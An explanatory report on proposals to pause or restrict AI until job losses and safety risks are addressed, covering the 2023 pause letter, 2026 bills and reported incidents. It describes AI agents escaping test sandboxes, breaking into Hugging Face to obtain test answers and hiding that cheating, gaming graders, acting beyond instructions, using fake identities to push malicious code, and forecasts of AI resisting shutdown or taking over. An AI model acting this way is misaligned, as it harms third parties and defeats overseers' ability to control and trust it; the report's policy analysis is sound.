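# Whether AI research should be restricted until job displacement and safety concerns are resolved

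## What "restricted until resolved" can mean

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners, legislators and, more recently, the heads of AI companies have proposed restricting artificial intelligence (AI) until one of its problems is solved. The two problems raised most often are that AI may take over people's work faster than they can find other work, and that AI systems may do serious harm or escape human control. Each proposal combines a restriction with some idea of when to lift it. The proposals differ widely in what they would restrict, and few would stop what most people would call AI research.

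Most proposed restrictions concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and those that companies are building to surpass them. Some concern only superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all kinds of thinking, though some bills define the word more broadly.

### Research, training, release and adoption

A new model goes from idea to workplace use in four stages: research, training, release and adoption. Researchers look for new methods, such as a more efficient way for a model to learn or a technique for looking inside a model to see how it arrives at an answer. In training, a company builds a particular model by running a learning procedure on a huge amount of text and other data, which can occupy a data centre for months for a frontier model. The company then releases the finished model as a paid service or as files that anyone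 can download. Adoption is when organisations start using the model in their work, such as when an insurer gives it claims that clerks used to handle.

The best-known proposal is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. A week later, the Institute's staff explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they did not want to ban AI research and development as a whole, or systems already on the market. A ban on training stronger models would therefore leave today's models in use, along with any job losses they cause.

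A limit on adoption restricts the use of AI but not research. An automation tax, for example, is meant to slow the use of technology that replaces workers by taxing it. The tax would discourage an insurer from automating its claims desk, but laboratories could still invent methods and train stronger models.

Restricting release falls between these two. The Future of Life Institute also proposed in 2023 that developers should need a licence to deploy a powerful system, and should get one only by proving the system safe, secure and ethical. A company could still build the model and use it internally, where it can also cause problems. In 2026, experimental OpenAI models that a release licence would not have covered got around a block on their internet access by exploiting a flaw in DNS, the internet's address system, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*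 (2026).

The usual precedent for restricting research itself comes from biology. In the 1970s, scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because of possible hazards. At a 1975 conference at Asilomar, they ruled out certain experiments and wrote safety rules for others. The closest proposal in the current AI debate is a limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. In the 2023 letter, the Institute instead wanted AI research to continue, with more of it going into making existing systems accurate, interpretable and trustworthy.

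Instead of restricting any of the four stages, a government can limit compute, the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models. Chips and buildings are easier to count than ideas. The Institute's staff suggested using the total computation in a training run to decide which runs a pause should cover, because most researchers at the time considered it a good proxy for a model's power. They also wanted owners of large pools of compute to register them. The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, a bill in the US Congress, targets the buildings. But the same chips can train new models, serve existing customers and run university experiments, so a general shortage would hold back all three.

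### What "until" can mean

A pause, or moratorium, is a halt to a named activity that is intended to be temporary, sometimes with a set end date. A conditional restriction either lasts until someone can show that a stated condition is met or begins only when one is met. The condition for lifting it is called its exit condition. A staged restriction lets developers proceed one step at a time, with a test to pass before each step. Staged restrictions often rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards or a halt.

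The 2023 letter combined a pause of at least six months with a condition. The Institute wrote that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive", and it wanted safety protocols that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Its staff conceded in the FAQs that wider governance work would take longer than six months. If the laboratories had agreed, the six months might have ended with the condition still unmet, and the letter gave no rule for that case.

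When OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September 2026, it set its own condition for resuming but no date. The pause followed unexpected behavior by its agents on US government websites. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps on its own, for instance by browsing the web and running programs. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as Condon reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). It resumed on October 1, less than two weeks later, after tightening its security and barring internet access, according to Radar Digital and to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This small example has the parts that any larger restriction would need: a named activity, a condition, and somebody who decides whether the condition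 is met.

### Displacement and safety

Displacement is the loss of a job, or of some of its tasks, because a machine now does the work. A model that does exactly what its user wants can cause it, and may displace more people than an unreliable one because employers can trust it with more. The harm reaches one occupation and one firm after another over years, so there is some chance to measure it and respond along the way. A government can replace a clerk's income for a time or pay for her to retrain, but it cannot easily give her back a career she liked or the standing that went with it.

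The safety concern covers a much wider range of harms. It includes misuse, such as using AI for a cyberattack or to help make a biological weapon, and agents that act against their instructions or go beyond them. In one of the cases OpenAI disclosed in September, agents gathering information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. Condon noted that the information was already public and that the commission reported no leak. The most extreme harm is a permanent loss of human control over AI systems that are more capable than people. No one could compensate for that afterwards, because the people who might arrange it would no longer be in charge.

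Someone can think the far end is very unlikely and still accept this difference in kind, which affects what a restriction would have to achieve. If a harm comes gradually and money can partly compensate for it, a government may reasonably let it begin and then correct course. If nobody can undo a harm, precautions have to work before it happens. The two concerns also need different remedies. Even generous unemployment insurance doesn't keep an agent within its instructions, and an agent that follows them perfectly can still put its user's staff out of work.

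Concerns about job displacement and safety both grow as models become more capable, so a single halt to training can look like an answer to both.

### From the 2023 letter to 2026

The letter of March 2023 asked, "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" and two sentences later raised the question of losing control of civilisation. It proposed different responses to the two concerns. For safety, the Institute wanted laboratories and independent experts to spend the pause writing shared protocols, which outside experts would audit, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. For jobs, it requested "well-resourced institutions" to cope with economic and political disruption, but no separate halt. More than 27,000 people had signed by early May, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the businessman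 Elon Musk and the economist Daron Acemoglu.

No pause followed. Six months later, Albergotti observed in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (2023) that companies and consumers had only adopted AI faster. After a year, Anthony Aguirre found in *The Pause Letter* (2024), written for the Institute, that the companies had if anything sped up and were investing vast sums in infrastructure to train larger models. Governments had acted in the meantime, though not to impose a halt. President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results with the US government, 28 countries had signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the European Parliament had passed the EU's AI Act. Support for a halt persisted mostly among campaigners. The idea regained wide attention in October 2025, when the Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on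 superintelligence.

By then the technology was very different, and it has changed again since. In December 2026 AI models write most of the code at the major AI companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, recalls in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that they took only four years to get there from barely managing a coherent line, and he describes similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. The strongest models work as agents, sometimes in large groups. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI is overtaking people in one domain after another. It is already speeding up scientific discovery and helping in the search for medical treatments, according to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Progress has quickened since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI plays a growing part in building the next generation of AI, as Amodei explains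 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

An incident in July 2026 led many people in the AI industry to support a slowdown. A swarm of OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task, including the AI start-up Hugging Face, and tried to break into the system that was grading their performance. The damage was slight. OpenAI temporarily halted development, and on July 28 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, petitioned the US government to help slow the field down, according to AFP's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026). They wanted safety and security measures to have time to catch up, ABC7 Los Angeles reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

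Further calls came in September. *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down* (Ruwitch and Martínez, 2026) linked the industry's change of mood to a string of such incidents and a high-profile resignation. Amodei now argued for slowing the growth of capabilities, though he thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. In the same month, legislators introduced bills against superintelligence in Britain and in the United States (the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act). Then OpenAI stopped training for the second time in three months.

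### The four positions

Some people want developers to stop building stronger AI until they can show that it is safe. Others want a stop, or at least limits on compute, until workers have protection against job displacement.

A third camp, which now includes the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, wants to proceed in stages. Anthropic's Amodei calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes testing, auditing and speed limits. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to agree on limits on how far superintelligence may go, with safeguards required before each advance, Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

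Others would not restrict AI development at all. President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there.

Some of their disagreement is about facts. Economists disagree about how many workers AI is displacing and how quickly. It is also unclear whether a slowdown would help those workers or only postpone their trouble. Tax, insurance and labour rules might protect them without restricting research. The safety dispute is partly about whether anyone can prepare for a system before it exists. Aguirre thinks companies that experiment until their models become clearly dangerous will slow down too late, while Amodei expects to learn most from the models themselves.

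Delay also does harm. Amodei says he feels urgency partly because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Whether a delay would improve safety enough to justify such losses depends partly on what China and other countries would do in the meantime.

Restricting research until problems are resolved also raises the question of who would decide that they are. Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow. He also asked whether the industry should police itself at all.

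## The case for stopping until AI is shown to be safe

People who want developers to stop building stronger AI disagree about how close the danger is, but most of them rely on some version of the same argument:

1. Developers cannot yet verify what their systems aim at.
2. The systems' capabilities are growing faster than that understanding.
3. Some failures of a sufficiently capable system would be irreversible and would affect everyone.
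4. So the burden of proof lies on those who build. They should show that a system is safe before they build it, and should not build it until they can.

The first three steps are factual claims or forecasts, and the events of 2026 support some of them much better than others. The last step also requires the moral principle that anyone who exposes others to a risk of irreversible harm must first show that the harm won't happen.

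### What a model aims at (premise 1)

Developers do not directly specify a frontier model's goals. Training adjusts a huge number of parameters until the model's answers score well, and developers then have to infer the model's goals from its behaviour. But a model whose goal is to score well will behave like one whose goal is to help for as long as helping earns high scores.

Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's research on making AI do what people intend, gave three lectures on AI risk in Toronto in November 2026. *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026) reported that he worries models are learning to game their grading. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reported that he also worries they can recognise a test and change their behaviour to suit the evaluator. If so, a good test result is weak evidence about a model's aims, and models are also becoming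 harder to monitor outside tests.

Gaming a test can lead AI models to attack real systems, as in the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, and had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking. It ran them in an isolated environment without direct internet access. The models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI (2026) said the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and went to extreme lengths for a narrow goal.

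The harm was limited. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026), the agents reached five customer datasets and some internal credentials, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it shipped. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. OpenAI also disclosed that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the incident, and a few more during other evaluations. It tightened its internal controls and accepted that this would slow its research.

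OpenAI had asked the models to hack, but not to attack another company. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents also tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. That makes a simple misunderstanding unlikely. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI staff later traced the breach to a test on May 7, two months earlier.

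A second test went wrong in the same month, this time at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models. On July 28 its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine test of hacking ability, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The testers had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, which AISI examined further in October, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a publicly developed software project. It created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, according to Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026).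 AISI knows of no real-world harm.

The institute partly blamed its own set-up. It had misconfigured the tasks so that they had no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive approaches. It also had not told the models to avoid manipulating people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction, Cyber Daily reported. This second admission is good evidence for premise 1, because professional evaluators had expected a restraint that the models lacked. The evaluators also saw signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" that were more severe than they had anticipated.

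Both July incidents happened in hacking tests with safeguards off, so they don't show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. OpenAI's September disclosures are slightly better evidence about ordinary use, because the agents that posted material from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet were gathering information, not hacking. The cases together support premise 1 well, because in each one the people running the system learned what it would do by watching it or finding out afterwards.

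### Capability and understanding (premise 2)

The best evidence on the speed of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on performance, computing power and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

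METR's estimate rests mainly on an index that combines many capability tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR could not tell whether the figure is lower because Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models are.

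Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That worry is reasonable for a company in a race, and for anyone who wants the race to slow down, but the redactions leave the public unable to judge how fast AI development is moving.

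However, Premise 2 compares two speeds, and METR measured only one of them. AI that accelerates research on capabilities may also accelerate research on safety, and many researchers are counting on it. Patel (2026), in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano*, summarises the plan as having AI systems work out how to control superintelligence while they help to build it. Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of success. The evidence that understanding is falling behind is therefore mostly the judgement of people who work on the problem, along with incidents that surprised developers and evaluators. I think the premise is probably true, but less well supported than the headline figure of "twice as fast" suggests.

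### Failures that nobody could reverse (premise 3)

Nothing that happened in 2026 was irreversible. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, OpenAI isolated the prototype model involved, and the project that Mythos 5 targeted suffered no known harm. The case for premise 3 therefore rests on a forecast about more capable systems.

Christiano began his lectures by forecasting a "high risk of an AI takeover" in the next three years. He means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them, including a president, would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Wells (2026) quotes both passages in *Driverless*. Christiano thinks many people would probably die during or soon after such a transition.

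He also said a system might prevent people from correcting the mistake by recruiting human allies and playing people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, the system could spread confusion about who was to blame, so that an ordinary person could not tell a problem with the AI from a government or company abusing it, Gibbs reported. In this argument, AI differs from most technologies because it might resist a recall.

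Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). In the interview with Patel, he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year. The two numbers are compatible, since a system with that power might not use it. Both estimates are judgments, because there is no record of past takeovers from which to calculate a rate, and other experts give very different figures. Christiano's estimate carries weight because he has just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he gave the interview as a private citizen.

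Evaluations of actual models are more reassuring about the present. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, though METR thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an earlier study of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. Such a deployment would be far short of a takeover but could be a first step towards one. If progress has doubled in speed, the low rating for July's models is also poor evidence about next year's.

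### What supporters of a halt ask for

The broadest appeal is a statement that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably". More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time, had signed it when the Center for AI Safety described it in its newsletter. One signatory wrote in Asia Times that this was a call for a ban, unlike the temporary pause of 2023. Meeting both conditions would not automatically end the ban, because the statement only rules out lifting it sooner.

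The Future of Life Institute listed economic displacement first among its concerns about superintelligence, but neither of its conditions for lifting the proposed ban mentions jobs. Workers would have a say only through the condition requiring public buy-in, which they could refuse for any reason.

PauseAI, a campaign group founded in the Netherlands in 2023 by the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma, wants AI development to stop earlier on the way to superintelligence. It calls for a pause on training the most powerful general-purpose systems, at least until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. After the pause, developers could train such a system only if they could guarantee its safety, and release it only if it had no dangerous capabilities. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee this. Other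 campaigners have drafted a treaty for this purpose.

Christiano himself makes a narrower request, that AI companies pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he told Patel, China could steal a superintelligence midway through its development, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Companies could meet this condition with good security, even if nobody had yet learned to verify a model's aims.

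In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill based on this argument, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on September 23, 2026. It combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause.

The ban covers the development and deployment of superintelligence, which the bill defines more broadly than most researchers do. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, applies the term to any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, and to any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of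 mass destruction. Critics argue that this wording already covers AI in use today.

According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the pause would start at once and apply to systems whose training takes 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before public release. The department would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of those capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The US would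 also seek a ban in the rest of the world through agreements and export controls.

In the sponsors' published summary, the pause depends only on rules for "safe and secure development and deployment". Job losses are not part of the condition, although Sanders often speaks about AI and job losses. The department could lift the pause while displacement was getting worse, or before anyone had solved the problem in premise 1, since the condition is a working regulator with rules, not a safe system. Each company would then bear the burden of proof when it applied for approval, but how much it had to prove would depend on rules that nobody has written yet.

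Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress when Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'’* (2026) covered it in September. Even the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants Congress to act on superintelligence, preferred "a more measured approach", Roll Call reported.

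### Whether the burden of proof is too heavy (premise 4)

The sponsors defend the burden of proof partly by quoting AI companies' own promises. Meta once promised to "stop development", OpenAI to "halt further development" and Anthropic to "pause the scaling" of its models if the technology advanced faster than their safeguards, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The office adds that none of them took meaningful steps to keep these promises. That was too harsh on OpenAI, which had halted development briefly after the July breach and stopped training again later in September. But OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume, and a legal burden of proof would take that decision away from it.

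Sanders also appeals to ordinary product safety. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reported that he compared AI to an unsafe toy that injures children and a restaurant that makes its customers sick in a Senate speech in December. These are poor examples for his purpose, because in both the authorities step in after somebody is harmed, which a supporter of a halt thinks would be too late. Nuclear reactors are a better comparison, because their operators need a licence before they start.

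Critics object that a rule like this would have stopped most of the technologies people now depend on. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) faults the Act for banning systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Cars were not safe in 1900, and nobody could have shown that they were. They still kill more than a million people a year, but engineers learned to make them safer, largely by studying crashes. Steam boilers exploded for decades before there were good rules for building them. The inventors could never have collected proof of safety if they had needed it first.

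Supporters reply that their burden of proof covers only harm that is both irreversible and global. Boiler explosions killed people nearby, but survivors could change the design, and no early car accident could have left society unable to regulate cars. They argue that society can keep learning by trial and error wherever it would survive the errors, which excludes only a few technologies, such as engineered pathogens.

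I think this reply answers the objection that the rule would have stopped nearly everything, but it makes the whole argument depend on premise 3, which has the least direct evidence. Someone who considers a takeover far-fetched will again class AI with cars and boilers. A conceivable global catastrophe can't be enough to justify stopping, because people can imagine one for almost any new technology. In the 1970s, some scientists feared that recombinant DNA research would cause a catastrophe, and regulators relaxed many of the rules after experiments showed that most of the work was safe.

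Developers should bear the burden of proving safety only where there is some positive reason to expect harm. There is now such a reason for frontier AI. Models have broken out of test environments and attacked real targets, and a board member of the OpenAI Foundation puts the chance of an AI takeover within a year at one in ten. Even if the chance were one in a thousand, no regulator would license a reactor that carried the same risk of a disaster on that scale.

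Deciding how much proof to demand is harder. Nuclear reactor designers can estimate how often each part fails and calculate the chance of an accident, but nobody has a comparable method for estimating the risk from an AI model's aims. If "shown to be safe" means a guarantee, as PauseAI's wording suggests, a pause could last indefinitely. The standard in the 2025 statement is scientific consensus, which is more attainable but vaguer.

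The reply also limits what supporters can ask for. An argument about irreversible global harm can justify stopping the training of systems that might plausibly cause it, but not withdrawing a weaker model that works reliably, even if it does work that an insurer's clerks used to do.

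## The case for stopping until workers are protected

People who want to pause AI until workers are protected are mainly concerned with cases like a reliable model replacing a team of insurance clerks. Their argument is about who gets the gains, who bears the losses, and how long workers have to respond.

### Who gains and who agreed to it

The gains from automating a job go first to the company that sells the machine and the employer that buys it, while the workers whose wages make up the saving have no part in the sale. *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), a report that Bernie Sanders commissioned from the Senate HELP Committee's minority staff, quotes AI companies describing these gains to investors and customers. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, lists "no workers compensation" (insurance for injuries on the job) and "no ongoing driver training" among the advantages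 of its product. The start-up Mechanize measures its potential market by the total income of workers.

Sanders's staff calculate that since 1973 American productivity has risen by 150% and corporate profits by more than 370%, while the average worker's real weekly pay has fallen by nearly $30. They expect AI to continue this pattern. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets weekly pay against hourly output, which makes a shorter working week look like a pay cut. It also leaves out benefits such as health insurance. Economists who use broader measures of pay find a narrower gap between pay and productivity.

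The argument depends on the fact that a change can produce enough gains to compensate the people it harms without their being compensated. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed counting a change as an improvement if the winners gain enough to cover the losers' losses, whether or not they pay. Suppose an insurer employs 100 clerks at $50,000 a year each and replaces them with a system that costs $1 million a year, saving $4 million a year. The clerks find other jobs that pay $20,000 less, so together they lose $2 million a year. The change passes Kaldor and Hicks's test because the insurer could cover that loss and still be $2 million ahead. But no law makes the insurer compensate the clerks, and if competition forces it to share the saving, the money goes to policyholders through lower premiums.

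Most of the complaint disappears if the clerks get the $2 million, but without it they are poorer while the country is richer. The case for a halt therefore rests on the political prediction that compensation won't come unless workers can insist on it first. Someone could accept every optimistic forecast of what AI will do for medicine and growth and still make that prediction.

The complaint that workers never agreed is weaker on its own. Clerks did not agree to spreadsheets either, and an economy in which nobody could lose a job without consenting would hardly change. Supporters reply that earlier workers could move to other jobs. The Senate staff argue that telling a laid-off factory worker to learn to code is no help if AI takes the coding job too. This reply holds only if AI spreads quickly across many occupations, so the sponsors of a halt rely heavily on forecasts of mass job loss.

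### Help that comes later, or doesn't

Unions' main example of a broken promise comes from trade policy. Economists defended freer trade partly by arguing that the winners could compensate the losers, and the United States set up Trade Adjustment Assistance to retrain and support workers whose jobs went abroad. Congress let the programme lapse for new applicants in 2022. AFL-CIO's *Resolution 7* (2026), adopted at the June convention of the largest American union federation, blames "cruel, cynical politics" for depriving nearly 200,000 workers of this help. A president of National Nurses United told the same convention that the promise of technology making work easier "has rung hollow", according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026).

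Some help for workers lasts, as unemployment insurance has since the 1930s. But the lapsed trade programme shows that a government can promise compensation, pay it for decades and then stop, when the people who need it have already lost their jobs and can do little about it.

The clerks' bargaining power lasts only until the system can handle the claims. Until then, a strike would stop the insurer from paying claims, so the clerks can trade their cooperation for retraining or a share of the savings. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a November 2026 brief published with the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute, argues that workers need "countervailing power" as employers deploy AI, and notes that some unions have already bargained for protection against displacement. Most clerks have no union to bargain for them. Outside construction, only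 5.9% of American private-sector workers belonged to one in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). A national halt would give non-union workers some of the leverage that unionised workers get from threatening to strike.

### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

On March 25, 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to create that leverage. They wanted to "give democracy a chance to catch up", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill is the clearest attempt so far to delay AI's growth until workers are protected and safety concerns are resolved.

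Under the U.S. Senate's version of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, nobody could start or continue building or upgrading an AI data centre, so work on half-finished sites would stop too. A site under one owner's control counts as an AI data centre if it passes either of two tests:

- The owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase that the bill does not define.
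- It can draw more than 20 megawatts, about what 16,000 American homes use on average, and has either liquid cooling or enough wiring to deliver 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers.

The 20-megawatt figure is therefore not a minimum, since a smaller site that runs AI at scale meets the first test. Replacing old chips with better ones would probably count as an upgrade, because the definition includes server racks and other equipment. But existing centres could keep running. Companies could train new models there, release them and sell them to the insurer, so the clerks could lose their jobs during the moratorium.

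The halt would last until Congress had passed one or more laws that "ensure" the following results, and one of those laws had expressly ended it. The federal government would have to review AI products before release, and approve them only if they are safe and effective and do not threaten the well-being of working families, privacy and civil rights, or "the future of humanity". Workers would have to benefit from the economic gains of AI and robotics, through policies that prevent job displacement and share AI companies' wealth with the public. New data centres could not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs at prevailing wages, and nearby communities would have the power to reject them.

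The condition on jobs goes further than the compensation argument requires. A clerk fully compensated for her loss would have no financial complaint, but the bill calls for policies that prevent displacement. It is doubtful that any law could ensure that, and Congress itself would judge whether a law had done so.

The bill would work mainly by changing who needs Congress to act. If Congress does nothing now, AI companies keep building and workers get no new protection, whereas under the moratorium the companies could not build until Congress acted. That would give them a reason to lobby for worker protections, or at least for a version they could accept. It would also give them a reason to lobby for repeal, which would let them resume building without accepting any new protections.

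Two further parts support the halt. The Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on each AI data centre's finances, energy and water use, wages, and numbers of temporary and permanent jobs. It could also inspect sites and issue subpoenas. The Commerce Department would block exports of chips, servers and networking equipment for AI data centres, or for training or running AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. Few if any countries have laws on all these points, so at first the ban would apply to allies as well as China. Sanders's office says the ban would stop a race to be the first country to "eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs".

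Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors. The summary accompanying *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) describes an approval test that protects "long-term economic and social stability," while the test in the Senate text protects the future of humanity. The change makes the bill sound more like a jobs measure and less like a response to the danger of losing control of AI.

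When the sponsors announced the bill, the Associated Press thought it unlikely to advance in either chamber (PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*). Its chances have improved since. In July New York imposed the first statewide moratorium, and in November voters passed 46 of 47 local and state measures restricting data centres, Giella reported. The Republican senator Josh Hawley then called for a national moratorium, and Sanders will have a Senate majority behind him when he tries again in January (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). But many opponents of data centres are worried about electricity bills, water and noise, and those who want cheaper electricity might settle for a law that addresses only that. An economist quoted in Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) warned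 that a coalition demanding accountability is not the same as one prepared to halt construction nationally.

A sudden halt could also put people out of work. When an interviewer said that stopping all AI data centres would cause an immediate recession, Sanders replied that investors should have thought of that before they put so much money into a technology whose makers call it dangerous. "Reap what you sow," he added, as quoted in *Bernie Sanders Says He Wants to Stop AI Data Centers* (Tangermann, 2026). Although that is a reasonable answer to investors, it is a poor one for workers, such as electricians, who would lose their jobs.

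### The forecasts behind the bill

Many of the bill's opening findings are warnings from people who build or buy AI. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, expects AI to fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, expects it to eliminate half of American white-collar jobs within a decade. In the best-known forecast, Dario Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%.

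Amodei's forecast runs until 2030, so nobody can yet say he was wrong. Employment studies have so far found smaller effects, and they differ on how much of the effect is due to AI. His forecast is a judgement, like the takeover estimates in the safety debate, and he knows more about what models will be able to do than about how fast an insurer will reorganise its claims desk. Executives also have a commercial reason to predict enormous savings on labour. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2023 that jobs were "definitely going to go away, full stop", but he tempered his predictions slightly in May 2026, according to *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026).

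The largest estimate of job losses comes from the Senate staff report of October 2025. The staff estimated that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs in ten years, well over half of the total. They started with a government database that lists 15,638 tasks for 774 occupations. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to rate whether machines could do each task within ten years fully, partially, with a human involved, or not at all. They combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks double, and converted the score into a percentage of workers displaced. Then they multiplied that percentage by the number of people in the occupation in 2023. For bookkeeping and accounting clerks, the result was 76%, or about 1.26 million jobs.

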